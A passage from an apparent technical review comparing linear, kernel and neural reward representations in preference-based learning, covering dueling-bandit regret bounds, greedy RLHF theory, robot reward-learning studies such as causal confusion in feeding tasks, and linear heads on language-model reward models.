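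### Kernels without the width condition

A kernel learner needs no linear approximation, because its prediction is exactly a weighted sum of the kernel's features. Its guarantees instead assume that we know a suitable kernel and that the true reward has a limited norm in the kernel's feature space, much like the limit B for a wide network. They replace the effective dimension with the maximum information gain, which *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback* (2026) writes as

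$$\Gamma(T) = \max \log\det\big(I + \rho^{-1}K\big),$$

where K holds the similarities among T points and ρ sets the strength of the penalty. This is the same kind of log-determinant as d̃, but it takes the worst case over all possible points instead of using the options on offer.

Since a very wide network acts like a kernel model, the learner could use the network's neural tangent kernel directly. After 1,000 comparisons, it would solve a convex problem with 1,000 coefficients instead of training a network with 10⁸⁴ weights. This would lose nothing, because neither the kernel model nor the wide network in the proof learns features.

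Mehta, Neopane and colleagues (2023), in *Kernelized Offline Contextual Dueling Bandits*, study a learner that chooses both the contexts and the options, and is judged only after its last comparison. It picks the context where the value of the best option is most uncertain, then compares a promising option with a random one. An option's Borda score is the share of random opponents it beats, and ordinary kernel regression can estimate it without a logistic loss. After T comparisons, the loss in the worst context is at most of order Γ(T)/√T, so here too Γ must grow more slowly than √T. The proof assumes that the Borda score, as well as the reward, has a limited norm. Mehta and colleagues call the assumption about the Borda score less than ideal, but support it with simulations in which the Borda score almost always had a smaller norm than the reward.

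Later work bounds the regret incurred during learning. MaxMinLCB, from *Bandits with Preference Feedback* (Pásztor, Kassraie and Krause, 2024), chooses the two options as moves in a two-player game. It chooses the first to maximize a cautious estimate of its chance of beating the second, and the second to minimize that estimate. Its regret bound is of order Γ√T/κ², where 1/κ² is about 485 million for rewards between −5 and 5. POP-BO, by Xu and colleagues, keeps one option from the previous round and has a regret bound of order (ΓT)^(3/4).

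*Bayesian Optimization from Human Feedback* (Kayal, Vakili and colleagues, 2025) improves this to √(ΓT) and removes κ. In each stage, its algorithm, MR-LPF, compares the pairs whose outcomes are most uncertain, then drops options that are unlikely to be the best. The remaining options have increasingly similar rewards, so the slope of the link function approaches its maximum of 0.25. The number of comparisons needed to find a nearly optimal option is of the same order as the number of noisy numerical scores that would be needed.

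The table shows what these bounds imply for 5 inputs, ignoring logarithms. It uses known limits on Γ, including a 2022 result by Kassraie and Krause for the neural tangent kernel of a ReLU network.

| Kernel | Limit on Γ(T) | MaxMinLCB | POP-BO | MR-LPF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Logarithmic | T^0.5 | T^0.75 | T^0.5 |
| Squared exponential | Power of log T | T^0.5 | T^0.75 | T^0.5 |
| Matérn, smoothness 2.5 | T^0.5 | T | T^1.13 | T^0.75 |
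| Neural tangent | T^0.8 | T^1.3 | T^1.35 | T^0.9 |

With the neural tangent kernel, only the √(ΓT) bound remains sublinear. The NDB bound has the same form in T as MaxMinLCB's, so NDB's condition on d̃ requires the data to vary in far fewer directions than the kernel allows. Logarithmic factors also matter, since the limit for the squared exponential kernel contains (log T)⁶, which is about 109,000 at T = 1,000.

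MR-LPF achieves its better rate on an easier problem, where the same options are available in every round. It can therefore discard a bad option permanently, whereas NDB's options change with the context.

### Rewards that no learner can find quickly

*On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes, 2026) gives guarantees for any class of bounded reward functions, without a kernel or a width condition. Its algorithm, GINOP, keeps every reward function that fits the past comparisons nearly as well as the best one. It then picks the pair of options with the highest total of predicted rewards plus a bonus, which measures how much the remaining functions disagree about the difference in reward between the two options.

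GINOP's regret bound depends on the eluder dimension. This is the length of the longest sequence of comparisons in which, at every step, some reward function in the class nearly matches the true one on all earlier comparisons but clearly differs on the next. If E is the eluder dimension and N the number of functions needed to approximate the whole class closely, the bound is of order

$$\sqrt{T\,E\log N} + \frac{E^2\log N}{\kappa}.$$

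For a linear reward, E and log N are both of order d, so the bound is d√T + d³/κ. The first term matches the known lower bound. With 10 features, rewards between −1 and 1, and the same constant on both terms, the second term is larger until about round 900,000. For kernels, the first term becomes Γ√T. It doesn't have the factor 1/κ² that appears in MaxMinLCB's leading term, but it doesn't grow more slowly with T.

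GINOP had lower regret than both NDB algorithms on a cosine reward over 2,000 rounds. However, Ben Yahmed and colleagues leave open how to carry out GINOP's search efficiently for general classes.

For neural networks, the eluder dimension can be enormous. Consider the reward

$$r(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\theta^\top x - 0.5),$$

where x and θ have length 1 and 100 entries each. A single hidden unit with a constant term computes it exactly. The reward reaches 0.5 at x = θ, but it is zero for all except about one in 20 million directions. Any comparison between two zero-reward options is an even coin toss, whatever θ is, so it reveals almost nothing about where the peak lies.

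If θ is random and the learner may offer any direction, the chance that it has offered an option with a positive reward after a million rounds is at most 10%. Until it does, it loses 0.5 in every round. This holds however the learner represents the reward. Dong, Yang and Ma proved in 2021 that finding the best option under a one-layer network can take a number of rounds exponential in the number of inputs, even when the learner sees numerical rewards without noise.

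The same example gives a lower bound on the eluder dimension. We can choose about 20 million directions so that no two have a dot product above 0.5. For each direction, there is a hidden unit that gives it a reward of 0.5 and all the others zero. If the true reward is zero everywhere, a learner could rule out these units one at a time, so the eluder dimension is at least about 20 million.

The NDB theorem doesn't contradict this, because it compares the learner with the best of the K options on offer. If those options are a few random directions, probably none is near the peak. The example also depends on how narrow the peak is. Without the constant 0.5, half of all directions would have a positive reward, and the learner would soon get useful information. So the result rules out a good guarantee that covers every small network, but it doesn't show that typical preferences are hard to learn.

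In 2023, Deb and colleagues made a different criticism of the upper bounds for neural bandits with numerical rewards. They showed that these bounds either can grow in proportion to T or assume that contexts are drawn independently from one distribution. The coin-toss rewards above show that the NDB bound has the first problem. When a bound grows in proportion to T, the analysis is too weak to guarantee learning, whereas Dong, Yang and Ma showed that no algorithm could succeed.

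### When greedy choice is enough

All the bandit algorithms so far deliberately explore. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, prove that a learner can do without an exploration bonus if its objective penalizes moving away from a reference policy π₀, such as the original language model. For a policy π, the objective is

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \frac{1}{\eta}\,D(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),$$

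where D is the KL divergence and a larger η means a weaker penalty. The best policy for a given reward is

$$\pi(a) \propto \pi_0(a)\,e^{\eta\,r(a)}.$$

"Greedy" here means putting the current estimate of r into this formula. The policy still chooses at random, and if rewards lie between 0 and 1, each answer's probability is at least e^(−η) times its probability under π₀. In each round, the learner draws one answer from this policy and the other from π₀.

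Its total regret is at most of order e^η E log(NT), where N is the number of candidate rewards and E is an eluder dimension, defined slightly differently from the earlier one. The regret grows only logarithmically in T because the policy changes smoothly with the reward, so a small error in the reward adds regret roughly proportional to the square of the error. The squared errors fall roughly as 1/t, so their sum grows roughly as log T. Without the penalty, a small error can make the learner switch to a worse answer, which adds regret proportional to the error itself.

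The drawback is a less demanding target. Suppose two answers have rewards of 1 and 0 and are equally likely under π₀. With η = 1, the policy with zero regret by this measure picks the better answer only 73% of the time, so its average reward is 0.27 lower than that of always picking the better answer. With η = 10, it picks the better answer 99.995% of the time, but the factor e^η in the bound rises from 2.7 to about 22,000.

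This target also explains why the narrow-peak example doesn't rule out the result. If the original model produces a good answer once in 20 million attempts, the best penalized policy produces one at most e^η times as often, so the learner isn't expected to do better. The theorem also requires a finite class that contains the true reward, an exact maximum likelihood fit and a bounded eluder dimension. Wu and colleagues tested it with linear models and six possible answers. Greedy learners had only slightly higher regret than learners with an exploration bonus.

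*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) counts as regret only the loss from the answer that the fitted reward ranks highest, not the loss from the answers shown to people during learning. By this measure, the total regret of greedy learning stays below a constant however long it runs. With a fixed dataset drawn from π₀, the expected loss shrinks exponentially as the number of comparisons grows.

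The proof assumes that, for every reward in the fitted class, the best answer to almost every prompt scores higher than all others by at least a fixed margin. Together with a compactness condition, this means that any reward that leads to a seriously wrong choice fits the data worse by a fixed amount, so the chance of ending up with such a reward falls exponentially.

Ordinary linear and neural classes don't meet this condition. Suppose two rewards in a class give different answers to a prompt the highest score. If we gradually change the weights of one into those of the other, the top answers must tie at some point. When the weights may take any value within a range, the tied reward is also in the class, and it has no margin. The theorem therefore suits a finite list of candidate rewards, each with a clear best answer to every prompt, better than it suits a network.

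Kang's simulations use a linear reward with 25 weights and six answers. Kang points out that the fitted class violates the margin condition because it includes a reward that scores every answer equally, but that the true reward has a clear margin. Kang rejected 46 randomly generated problems before finding one in which the best answer led by at least 0.2 in all 20,000 contexts. In that problem, the online learner almost always identified the best answer well before round 100. Neither Kang nor Wu and colleagues tested a neural reward.

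## Which reward representation works for robots and control tasks?

In robot tasks, people compare trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions such as a lane change or a swing at a golf ball. An optimizer then searches for the trajectory with the highest learned reward, which may be unlike any that people compared. A reward function can therefore predict ordinary comparisons well and still lead to bad behaviour. Linear rewards work well on robots when a designer can supply the right features. Neural networks can learn without such features, but they usually need many more comparisons and can fail badly once a robot acts on the rewards they learn.

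### Two approaches from 2017

*Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) taught a simulated car to drive by asking people to choose between pairs of trajectories. The reward was a weighted sum of a few hand-made features. A later driving test from the same line of research used four features: the distance to the other car, the speed, the heading angle and the distance to the nearest lane centre. People's answers therefore only had to determine four weights.

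The program generated each pair of trajectories from scratch to make the answer as informative as possible. In simulation, it found the right reward faster than methods that didn't choose their questions or chose them from a ready-made list. In a user study, the program learned similar rewards for different people. The people may have had similar tastes, or the features may have been too coarse to show the differences.

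*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used neural networks to assign a reward to each step, without hand-made features. The networks received the robot's observations and actions or, in Atari games, the last four observations. People compared clips of one to two seconds, and a clip's reward was the sum of the rewards for its steps. While people answered, the robot kept training on the current reward and producing new clips.

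In eight simulated tasks, robots trained with 700 human comparisons per task nearly matched robots trained on the true reward. The Atari games took 5,500 comparisons each, and the results were worse. On Qbert, the program never got past the first level. On Enduro, a racing game, it beat the same kind of learner trained on the true score, because people rewarded any progress towards passing another car. The team also taught a one-legged robot to do backflips, a task with no known reward formula, with 900 comparisons in under an hour.

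The robot results come from a single run per task with human answers, and one of the researchers gave the answers for two of the tasks. The results also don't show that the robots needed a neural reward. According to the paper, the true rewards in these tasks are at most quadratic in the features, so a linear reward that included squares and products of the features might have worked too, but the team didn't try one. The case for neural rewards is stronger for Atari, where the input is a screen image and no features were available.

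### How linearity helps to choose questions

Suppose trajectory A is 2 metres per second faster than B but passes 1 metre closer to another car. If a passenger reliably prefers A, the weights must satisfy

$$2w_{\text{speed}} - w_{\text{distance}} > 0.$$

As with Shi and Knox's questions about car journeys, each answer divides the space of possible weights with a plane and rules out one side. If each answer rules out half of the remaining space, 1/32,768 of the original space is left after 15 answers.

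Real passengers sometimes give the "wrong" answer, so Sadigh and colleagues make the weights that disagree with an answer less probable instead of discarding them. They look for the question whose answer is expected to remove the most probability from the space of weights. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) explains that this objective is submodular, meaning that a question adds less the more questions have come before it. This gives some theoretical guarantees for choosing one question at a time.

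The method's objective is flawed because it gives the best possible score to a pair of identical trajectories, even though comparing them provides no information. For such a pair, every list of weights gives each answer a probability of one half, so either answer halves the total probability before rescaling.

A better objective is the information gain, the uncertainty about the answer minus the part that comes from the person's own inconsistency:

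$$\text{gain} = H(\text{answer}) - \mathbb{E}_r\big[H(\text{answer} \mid r)\big],$$

where H measures uncertainty in bits. Suppose two rewards are equally likely. If both predict a 50% chance of A, the gain is 1 − 1 = 0. If one predicts 95% and the other 5%, the gain is 1 − 0.29 = 0.71 bits. This objective favours questions that the person can answer easily and the learner can't yet predict.

To estimate the gain for a linear reward, the learner draws a single batch of perhaps a thousand weight vectors. With four features, computing a trajectory's reward from each vector takes four multiplications. The distribution over the weights given the answers also has a single peak, so it is easy to sample from.

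With a neural network, the answers don't cut down a simple region of possible weights. Christiano and colleagues trained three networks on different samples of the answers and asked about the clips on which their predictions differed most. They call this a crude approximation, and on some tasks it did worse than picking clips at random.

### Gaussian processes for a few inputs

A Gaussian process allows curved rewards while keeping a usable measure of uncertainty. Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, start with the assumption that trajectories with similar features have similar rewards. For feature lists x and x′, the similarity is

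$$k(x, x') = e^{-\theta\|x - x'\|^2},$$

minus a term that sets the reward of one reference trajectory to zero. With θ = 1, the similarity is 0.78 for trajectories 0.5 apart and 0.02 for trajectories 2 apart. An answer therefore reveals a lot about nearby trajectories and little about distant ones. The kernel learners for bandits use the same idea.

After a few answers, the exact distribution over rewards is no longer normal. Bıyık and colleagues replace it with a normal distribution centred on the most probable rewards, and set its spread from the curvature of the log-probability there. The information gain of a question then depends only on the means, variances and covariance of two rewards, so the learner doesn't need to sample whole functions.

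The first experiments compared the Gaussian process with a linear reward in two simulations, the four-feature driving task and a robot that tosses a capsule into baskets. When the true reward was linear, the linear learner learned faster, but the Gaussian process caught up. The Gaussian process did better when the true reward was a random quadratic, and the linear learner's accuracy varied widely depending on how close the quadratic was to linear.

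Ten people then taught a real robot arm to play a form of mini-golf. Each person secretly gave eight targets different scores. The robot could vary the speed and angle of its shot, which were also the only two features of the reward. For each method, the person answered 15 questions, then the robot played its best shot and the person rated it from 1 to 9.

| Reward | Questions | Correct predictions | Rating of the final shot |
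|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | Chosen | 74% | 6.9 |
| Linear | Chosen | 62% | 3.4 |
| Gaussian process | Random | 62% | 5.1 |

The linear reward failed because a weighted sum of speed and angle is highest at the edge of the robot's range, so it can rank a hard shot or a soft one highest, but never a medium one. The difference in ratings is large and fits this explanation. The difference in accuracy is less certain because each person answered only five test questions, and it amounts to about six answers out of 50. The Gaussian process with random questions predicted no better than the linear reward with chosen ones, so its success depended on the choice of questions as well as the curved reward.

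The task also put the linear reward at a disadvantage, which a designer could have reduced by adding the squares of speed and angle, and their product, as features. With the resulting five features, the reward could peak in the middle of the range. The study didn't include this version.

Gaussian processes become less attractive as features are added. When the group later tested a simulated swimming robot with 10 features and a linear true reward, the Gaussian process still performed worse than the linear learner after 200 questions. It also took more than 80 seconds to choose a single question.

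*Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (Katz, Maleki and colleagues, 2021) keeps the hand-made driving features and adds one that a neural network learns from users' preferences. The reward is a weighted sum of all the features. Adding the learned feature improved predictions over the hand-made features alone and led to different driving for each user, which fits the suspicion that the hand-made features were too coarse.

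### Accurate predictions, bad behaviour

The most detailed study of how neural rewards fail on robots is *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, by Tien, He and colleagues (2022). They trained networks on 52,326 comparisons per task, whose answers they computed from a known reward. They then trained a robot on the learned reward and measured how often it succeeded. The three tasks were touching a target with an arm (Reacher), feeding a patient with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a patient's arm.

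| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The problem was the learned reward, not the optimizer. In Feeding, the learned reward gave the bad behaviour a total of 277 and the behaviour trained on the true reward only 124.

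In nearly all the training trajectories, the spoon approached from in front of the face. Moving it forwards therefore brought it closer to the mouth, and the network learned to reward forward movement instead of closeness. The robot pushed the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head. In Reacher, high speed correlated slightly with high reward in the data, so the arm folded up and spun as fast as it could.

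Increasing the number of comparisons from 780 to 52,326 raised the success rate from 4% to 10% in Reacher, from 5.7% to 60.3% in Feeding and from zero to 1.3% in itch scratching. These gains are smaller than one might expect from 67 times as many comparisons, but the number of trajectories rose only eightfold, from 40 to 324, because each dataset consists of every possible pair. If few of those trajectories go behind the head, comparing them in every combination won't make up for the missing examples.

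In Reacher, performance fell almost steadily as the team left in more irrelevant inputs, such as joint angles and speeds. Removing irrelevant inputs didn't help in Feeding, because the misleading input there, the spoon's position relative to the mouth, was also necessary for the reward.

Leaving out a relevant input was just as harmful. When the network's input didn't include the food's location, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and it succeeded 4% of the time. With the location included, a learned reward in the same experiment reached 97.3%. That is far above the 60.3% in the table, probably because this experiment used a larger network. The paper reports that larger networks helped in Feeding with the largest dataset but gave no consistent benefit elsewhere.

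Christiano and colleagues had found that a reward trained only on early clips could go wrong in a similar way. On Pong, the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, so it played endless rallies. They addressed this by continuing to collect comparisons during training. When Tien and colleagues tried this for 50 rounds, adding 10 new trajectories each time, the robot still performed poorly. They also tried penalizing the robot for leaving the training data, which is similar in spirit to Zhu and colleagues' pessimism, but the robot performed even worse. The penalty came from another trained network, which gave the optimizer a second set of errors to exploit.

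### Would a linear reward fail in the same way?

Tien and colleagues' analysis suggests that a linear reward with the same inputs would also have failed, though they didn't train one. In Feeding, the network's reward rose at a nearly constant rate as the spoon moved forwards, even beyond the mouth, so it was close to linear in that input. Unlike a weighted sum of the raw positions, a network could have learned a reward that starts to fall once the spoon passes the mouth.

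A simplified version shows what better features would change. Let z be the spoon's position along a line, with the mouth at zero and negative values in front of it. The true reward is −|z|. If every training trajectory stays in front of the mouth, −|z| = z, so the reward z fits all the comparisons. At z = 0.3, behind the mouth, the reward z gives +0.3, but the true reward is −0.3.

Now suppose the designer adds the distance |z| as a feature but keeps z:

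$$r = a|z| + bz.$$

In front of the face, this equals (b − a)z, so the comparisons determine only that b − a = 1. The true weights are a = −1 and b = 0, but a small penalty on squared weights would give a = −0.5 and b = 0.5. The reward is then zero at the mouth and everywhere behind it, so it doesn't penalize the robot for moving past the mouth. This is the earlier problem of undetermined weights. If the designer removes z and keeps only the distance, comparisons from in front of the face are enough to learn a reward that is also correct behind it.

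Hand-made features protect the robot only if the designer leaves out misleading ones. A linear reward that includes joint speed could make the arm spin just as the network did. With a weight of 0.05, speed adds a harmless 0.2 to the reward at a speed of 4, but 10 at a speed of 200.

The itch-scratching task supports the same point. A scratch counts only if the tool touches the right spot, has moved since the last contact and doesn't press too hard. The network had all the necessary measurements but didn't learn to combine them. Performance rose sharply when the team added a single input that records whether a scratch has occurred. A linear reward could use that input directly, but it couldn't express all three conditions as a weighted sum of the raw measurements.

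A small error in a linear reward can be dangerous. Sadigh (2017) considers a self-driving car that predicts a human driver's actions from a learned reward in *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*. The learned reward may be wrong because the driver's true reward isn't a weighted sum of the chosen features, or because the designer missed a feature. In a simulated intersection, a deviation of 0.025 from the learned reward was enough for the car to violate its safety requirement. In a lane change, it took 0.11. Sadigh then used 100 comparisons to estimate how large the error could be and settled on a bound of 0.1. By that estimate, the learned reward was good enough for the lane change but not for the intersection.

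### Networks for the questions, a linear reward for the robot

*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) presents EARS, a method that uses neural networks to choose which questions to ask and a linear reward for training. It is meant for tasks where trying out bad behaviour is expensive or unsafe, such as giving insulin to a patient.

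In the first stage, two copies of the language model Gemini 3 play a stakeholder and a facilitator. They discuss what people might want from the task, then write a small set of features as short programs. For pandemic policy, the features might be the share of people in critical condition and the strictness of the lockdown.

In the second stage, EARS generates artificial trajectories by drawing a random total for each feature. A question might compare a strict lockdown that has few critical cases with a looser one that has more. To make the choice easier, the two options differ in at most two features. To choose a question, EARS trains 10 small networks on the answers so far and picks the pair on which their predicted choice probabilities vary most. Once it has all the answers, it fits one linear reward to them with the usual logistic loss.

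A linear final reward makes sense because a robot in training needs a reward at every step, while an invented trajectory has only feature totals and no individual steps. With a linear reward, as with successor features, weights learned from totals also apply to single steps. A network trained on totals could rank whole trajectories, but it wouldn't provide a reward for each step.

The reason for using networks to choose the questions is weaker. Noisy answers don't rule out any weights for certain, so the method needs a measure of the remaining uncertainty, which a group of networks provides. But the networks may differ over curves in the reward that the final weighted sum can't represent, and questions about those curves would be partly wasted. Ten linear rewards trained on different samples of the answers would avoid this problem, but the study doesn't test them.

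EARS also has a version for answers without noise, which needs no networks. For each pair, it finds the smallest and largest reward differences possible under any weights consistent with the answers so far. If the smallest is negative and the largest is positive, those answers don't determine which of the two is preferred. Among such pairs, the method asks about the one with the widest range. This is again the method of cutting the space of weights with planes.

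The study scores a learned reward by how well it ranks 500 simulated trajectories, where 1 means the same order as the true reward and 0 means no relation. With 2,000 noisy answers, EARS scored 0.73 and 0.94 on two pandemic rewards and 0.74 and 0.71 on two insulin rewards. When the team replaced the designed features with the simulator's raw observations, the insulin scores fell to 0.44 and 0.07. Both versions ended in a linear reward, so the drop came from the change in features.

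These scores are probably too favourable. The true reward applies to real steps, which invented trajectories don't have, so the team used a substitute reward to answer the questions. They fitted it to the true ranking of the same 500 trajectories that they used for scoring.

A second experiment avoids this problem by having Gemini 3 answer the questions from a written description of the goals. For one insulin reward, EARS scored 0.85, compared with 0.27 when Gemini 3 wrote a reward function directly from the same description. For the other, EARS scored 0.89, compared with 0.79. On one of the traffic rewards, EARS did worse than the directly written function. The researchers consider the noise-free version a good fit for answers from a language model, so the networks may not have contributed to these results.

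EARS also needed far fewer answers than a neural reward trained on real trajectories, but this comparison is weak evidence about linear and neural rewards in general. The neural baseline used different features and was trained on random questions. According to the paper's appendix, it also took each trajectory as one long list of numbers, which would be about 60,000 inputs in the pandemic task (192 steps with 312 observations each). Christiano and colleagues' networks avoided such large inputs by scoring one step at a time and adding up the scores. A second neural baseline, which took feature totals as input instead, came much closer to EARS and sometimes matched it.

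Nobody in the study trained a robot or a policy on the learned rewards, so the results don't rule out the kind of failure Tien and colleagues found. No people answered the questions either. Someone who can easily compare two golf shots may find it much harder to choose between two sets of pandemic totals, particularly when no real policy could produce them.

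## Which reward representation works for scoring language-model answers?

A robot's designer can measure speed or distance, but an answer to a question has no ready-made list of measurements. Reward models for text therefore take their features from inside a language model. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, describe the usual method. The language model reads the prompt followed by the answer and produces a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token (a word or part of a word). The last token's hidden state in the final layer can reflect the whole text, so it serves as the feature list. A linear head then replaces the layer that would normally predict the next word:

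$$r(x,y) = w^\top f_\theta(x,y).$$

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, f is the feature list, w is the head's weights, and θ is the weights in the rest of the network. In Llama 3 8B, an open language model from Meta, f has 4,096 entries and θ contains billions of weights.

This formula gives a linear reward only if θ stays fixed. Developers train either the head alone, a small network on frozen features, or the whole model.

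| What training changes | Weights to fit | Theory that applies |
|---|---|---|
| The linear head | 4,096 for Llama 3 8B | Linear theory, if the true reward is a weighted sum of the frozen features |
| A small network on frozen features | About 590,000 in one typical case | Neural convergence theory, with the frozen features as inputs |
| The whole language model | Billions | No linear theory, because the features change during training |

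LoRA, a common shortcut, trains a small number of extra weights inside the language model. This still changes the features, so LoRA belongs in the last row.

The source of the frozen features also matters. They may come from a model trained only to predict text, or from a reward model already trained on many thousands of comparisons. A linear head on the reward model's features can do well because the earlier training of the whole network shaped them.

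### Small networks on frozen features

Sun and colleagues prove that a network on frozen features can learn the true reward differences. They assume that the reward is a smooth function of the features, that near-certain choices are rare, and that training comes close enough to the best fit. With d features and n comparisons, their bound on the error in the choice probabilities shrinks, ignoring logarithms, like

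$$n^{-\frac{(1+\alpha)\beta}{(1+\alpha)\beta+d}},$$

where β measures smoothness and α is larger when near-certain choices are rarer. With 2,048 features, β = 2 and α = 1, the exponent is −1/513. Halving the bound would take more than 10¹⁵⁴ times as many comparisons, so the theorem can't explain why training on 40,000 comparisons works.

The paper's experiments consist of more than 12,000 training runs, each using frozen features and 5,000 to 40,000 comparisons. Some runs trained a small network with the Bradley–Terry loss. Others trained a network or boosted trees (sums of many small decision trees) to predict, for each answer separately, whether it had won its comparison. The experiments measured how much a language model's output improved when the reward was used to pick the best of 500 answers. Predicting wins separately usually worked better, but Bradley–Terry did better when fewer than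 10% of the labels were wrong.

None of these runs used a linear head, so they show that a small network can work but not that the task needs one. The labels also came from another reward model instead of people.

Sun and colleagues also recommend comparing answers to different prompts. Such answers tend to differ more in quality, which makes mistakes rarer. In the experiments, these comparisons helped most when answers to the same prompt were similar. In principle, they would also fix the constants that same-prompt comparisons leave undetermined. But if the simulated annotator had learned only from same-prompt pairs, its constants were arbitrary. The experiments don't show whether people could reliably judge that a poem answers one prompt better than a program answers another.

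*Reusing Embeddings*, a follow-up by Sun, Shen and colleagues (2025), compares using frozen features with training inside the language model. The frozen features came from Gemma 2B, a small Google language model. The comparison models were Gemma 2B itself, trained with LoRA, and GPT-2, an older and weaker model. All of them were trained on 500 to 10,000 simulated labels on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless prompts.

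| Reward model | Training time for 10,000 comparisons | Hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees on frozen features | 8 seconds | CPU |
| Small network on frozen features | 28 seconds | CPU |
| GPT-2 | 15 minutes | GPU |
| Gemma 2B with LoRA | 79 minutes | GPU |

The models that used frozen features beat GPT-2 throughout. They matched Gemma 2B on the Harmless prompts and did as well or better when labels were few or unreliable. On the Helpful prompts, Gemma 2B did better and gained more from additional and cleaner labels.

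### How good is a linear head?

*Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) is one of the few papers that directly compare a linear reward with a fully trained model. On Anthropic's human comparisons, it reports 66% accuracy for the linear reward and 62% for GPT-2. Since GPT-2 also did worse than frozen Gemma features in the previous test, this result may reflect the weakness of GPT-2 more than the strength of linear rewards.

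Linear heads on small language models do worse on the same kind of data. In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026), they correctly predict 58–62% of choices on HH-RLHF, which combines Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. On Nectar, where GPT-4 ranked the answers, they reach 75–80%. Training the language model itself on preferences first usually changed accuracy by less than 3 percentage points. Much of the information a linear head can use was therefore already present after ordinary pre-training. These results don't show how well the same models would do if developers trained them fully as reward models.

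The paper attributes the low HH-RLHF scores to noisy labels, because two annotators agree only about 63% of the time. But agreement between annotators is not a ceiling on accuracy. If each annotator sides with the majority with probability q on every pair, two annotators agree with probability

$$q^2 + (1-q)^2.$$

This is 63% when q is about 75%, so a perfect model could predict about 75% of individual choices. If some pairs are clear to everyone and the rest are coin tosses, the limit could be as low as 63%. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, trained a language-model reward on the helpfulness comparisons alone and reached 72.6% on helpfulness test pairs. The linear heads were probably well below the limit, at least for that half of the data.

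*Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) found a similar accuracy of about 61% on 8,000 held-out HH-RLHF pairs. Its language model, Ouro 2.6B, passes the text through the same layers several times. A head trained on pairs and one trained on single replies were about equally accurate, and both rank a pair by subtracting one weighted sum from another. An earlier version, which cut off the ends of long texts and differed in other details, reached only 55.5–57.0%. Extracting the features badly can therefore lower accuracy by several points, a large share of a linear head's advantage over guessing.

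The best layer for a linear head is not always the last. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation* reports that accuracy for one of its small models, Qwen 3 0.6B, peaked around layer 15, roughly halfway through the network. *reward-lens* (2026) found that in Skywork, a fully trained reward model with a single linear head, the reward difference between two answers reaches half its final value only about 90% of the way through. These results are compatible because a new head can extract useful information from the middle layers, while Skywork's own head depends on how the last layers process that information.

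Pukdee and colleagues' test with four datasets showed that accuracy also depends on which comparisons the head learns from. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) kept the head's training data fixed and changed the features. It froze Llama reward models that had learned from a weaker model's labels, then trained new heads on correct labels from the HelpSteer3 dataset. Features from a training method called ANCHOR beat those from the simplest method by 4.1 points on HelpSteer3, 4.9 on Anthropic's helpfulness data and 0.9 on UltraFeedback. All the heads were linear, so the gains came from how the rest of the network had been trained.

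Better accuracy on a benchmark may not help a developer choose answers. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) trained linear heads on frozen features from models that process both images and text. Retraining a head on checked outputs from the model in use made the head better at picking captions but lowered its benchmark accuracy. Those outputs contain the mistakes that the head will have to recognize, and benchmark pairs may lack them.

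None of these studies trains a linear head, a small network and the full model on the same human comparisons with the same language model. The evidence supports starting with a linear head, which takes little compute to train and often works well, but it doesn't show how much less accurate a linear head is than the other two.

### Scores for named qualities

A reward model with a single output head doesn't show why an answer received its score. ArmoRM, the reward model of Wang and colleagues, first predicts 19 named qualities, such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. It does this with a linear layer on frozen Llama 3 8B features, trained on numerical ratings from eight datasets. Ratings contain information that comparisons discard, since a pair of answers rated 1 and 5 has the same winner as a pair rated 2 and 3.

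A second, small network uses the prompt to set the weight of each quality. Suppose one answer scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety, while another scores 0.4 and 0.9. For a maths question, weights of 0.8 and 0.2 give totals of 0.76 and 0.50, so the first answer wins. For a question about poisons, weights of 0.2 and 0.8 give 0.34 and 0.80, so the second wins. The reward is still a weighted sum of the frozen features within one prompt, but not across prompts, because the weights change.

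Most of the ratings correlated strongly with length, so ArmoRM subtracts a multiple of the verbosity score from each quality's score. The multiple is chosen to make the correlation zero on a reference dataset. This adjustment is possible only because verbosity has its own score.

ArmoRM scored 89.0% on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs in which the better answer is known. The Bradley–Terry reward model that supplied its frozen features scored 83.6%. The gain came from reasoning, safety and difficult chat questions, while accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 99.4% to 96.9%. ArmoRM also learned from additional ratings and comparisons, so its design may not account for the whole gain.

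In *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs*, Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) ask a language model for 13 scores for each answer, such as factuality, readability and relevance. Logistic regression then combines these scores with the answer's length, which leaves only 14 weights to learn from human comparisons. To test stability, the team trained pairs of reward models on separate sets of 10,000 comparisons, then used one model of each pair to pick the best of up to 256 answers. The two models' scores for the chosen answer differed less under the 14-weight method than under ordinary reward modelling.

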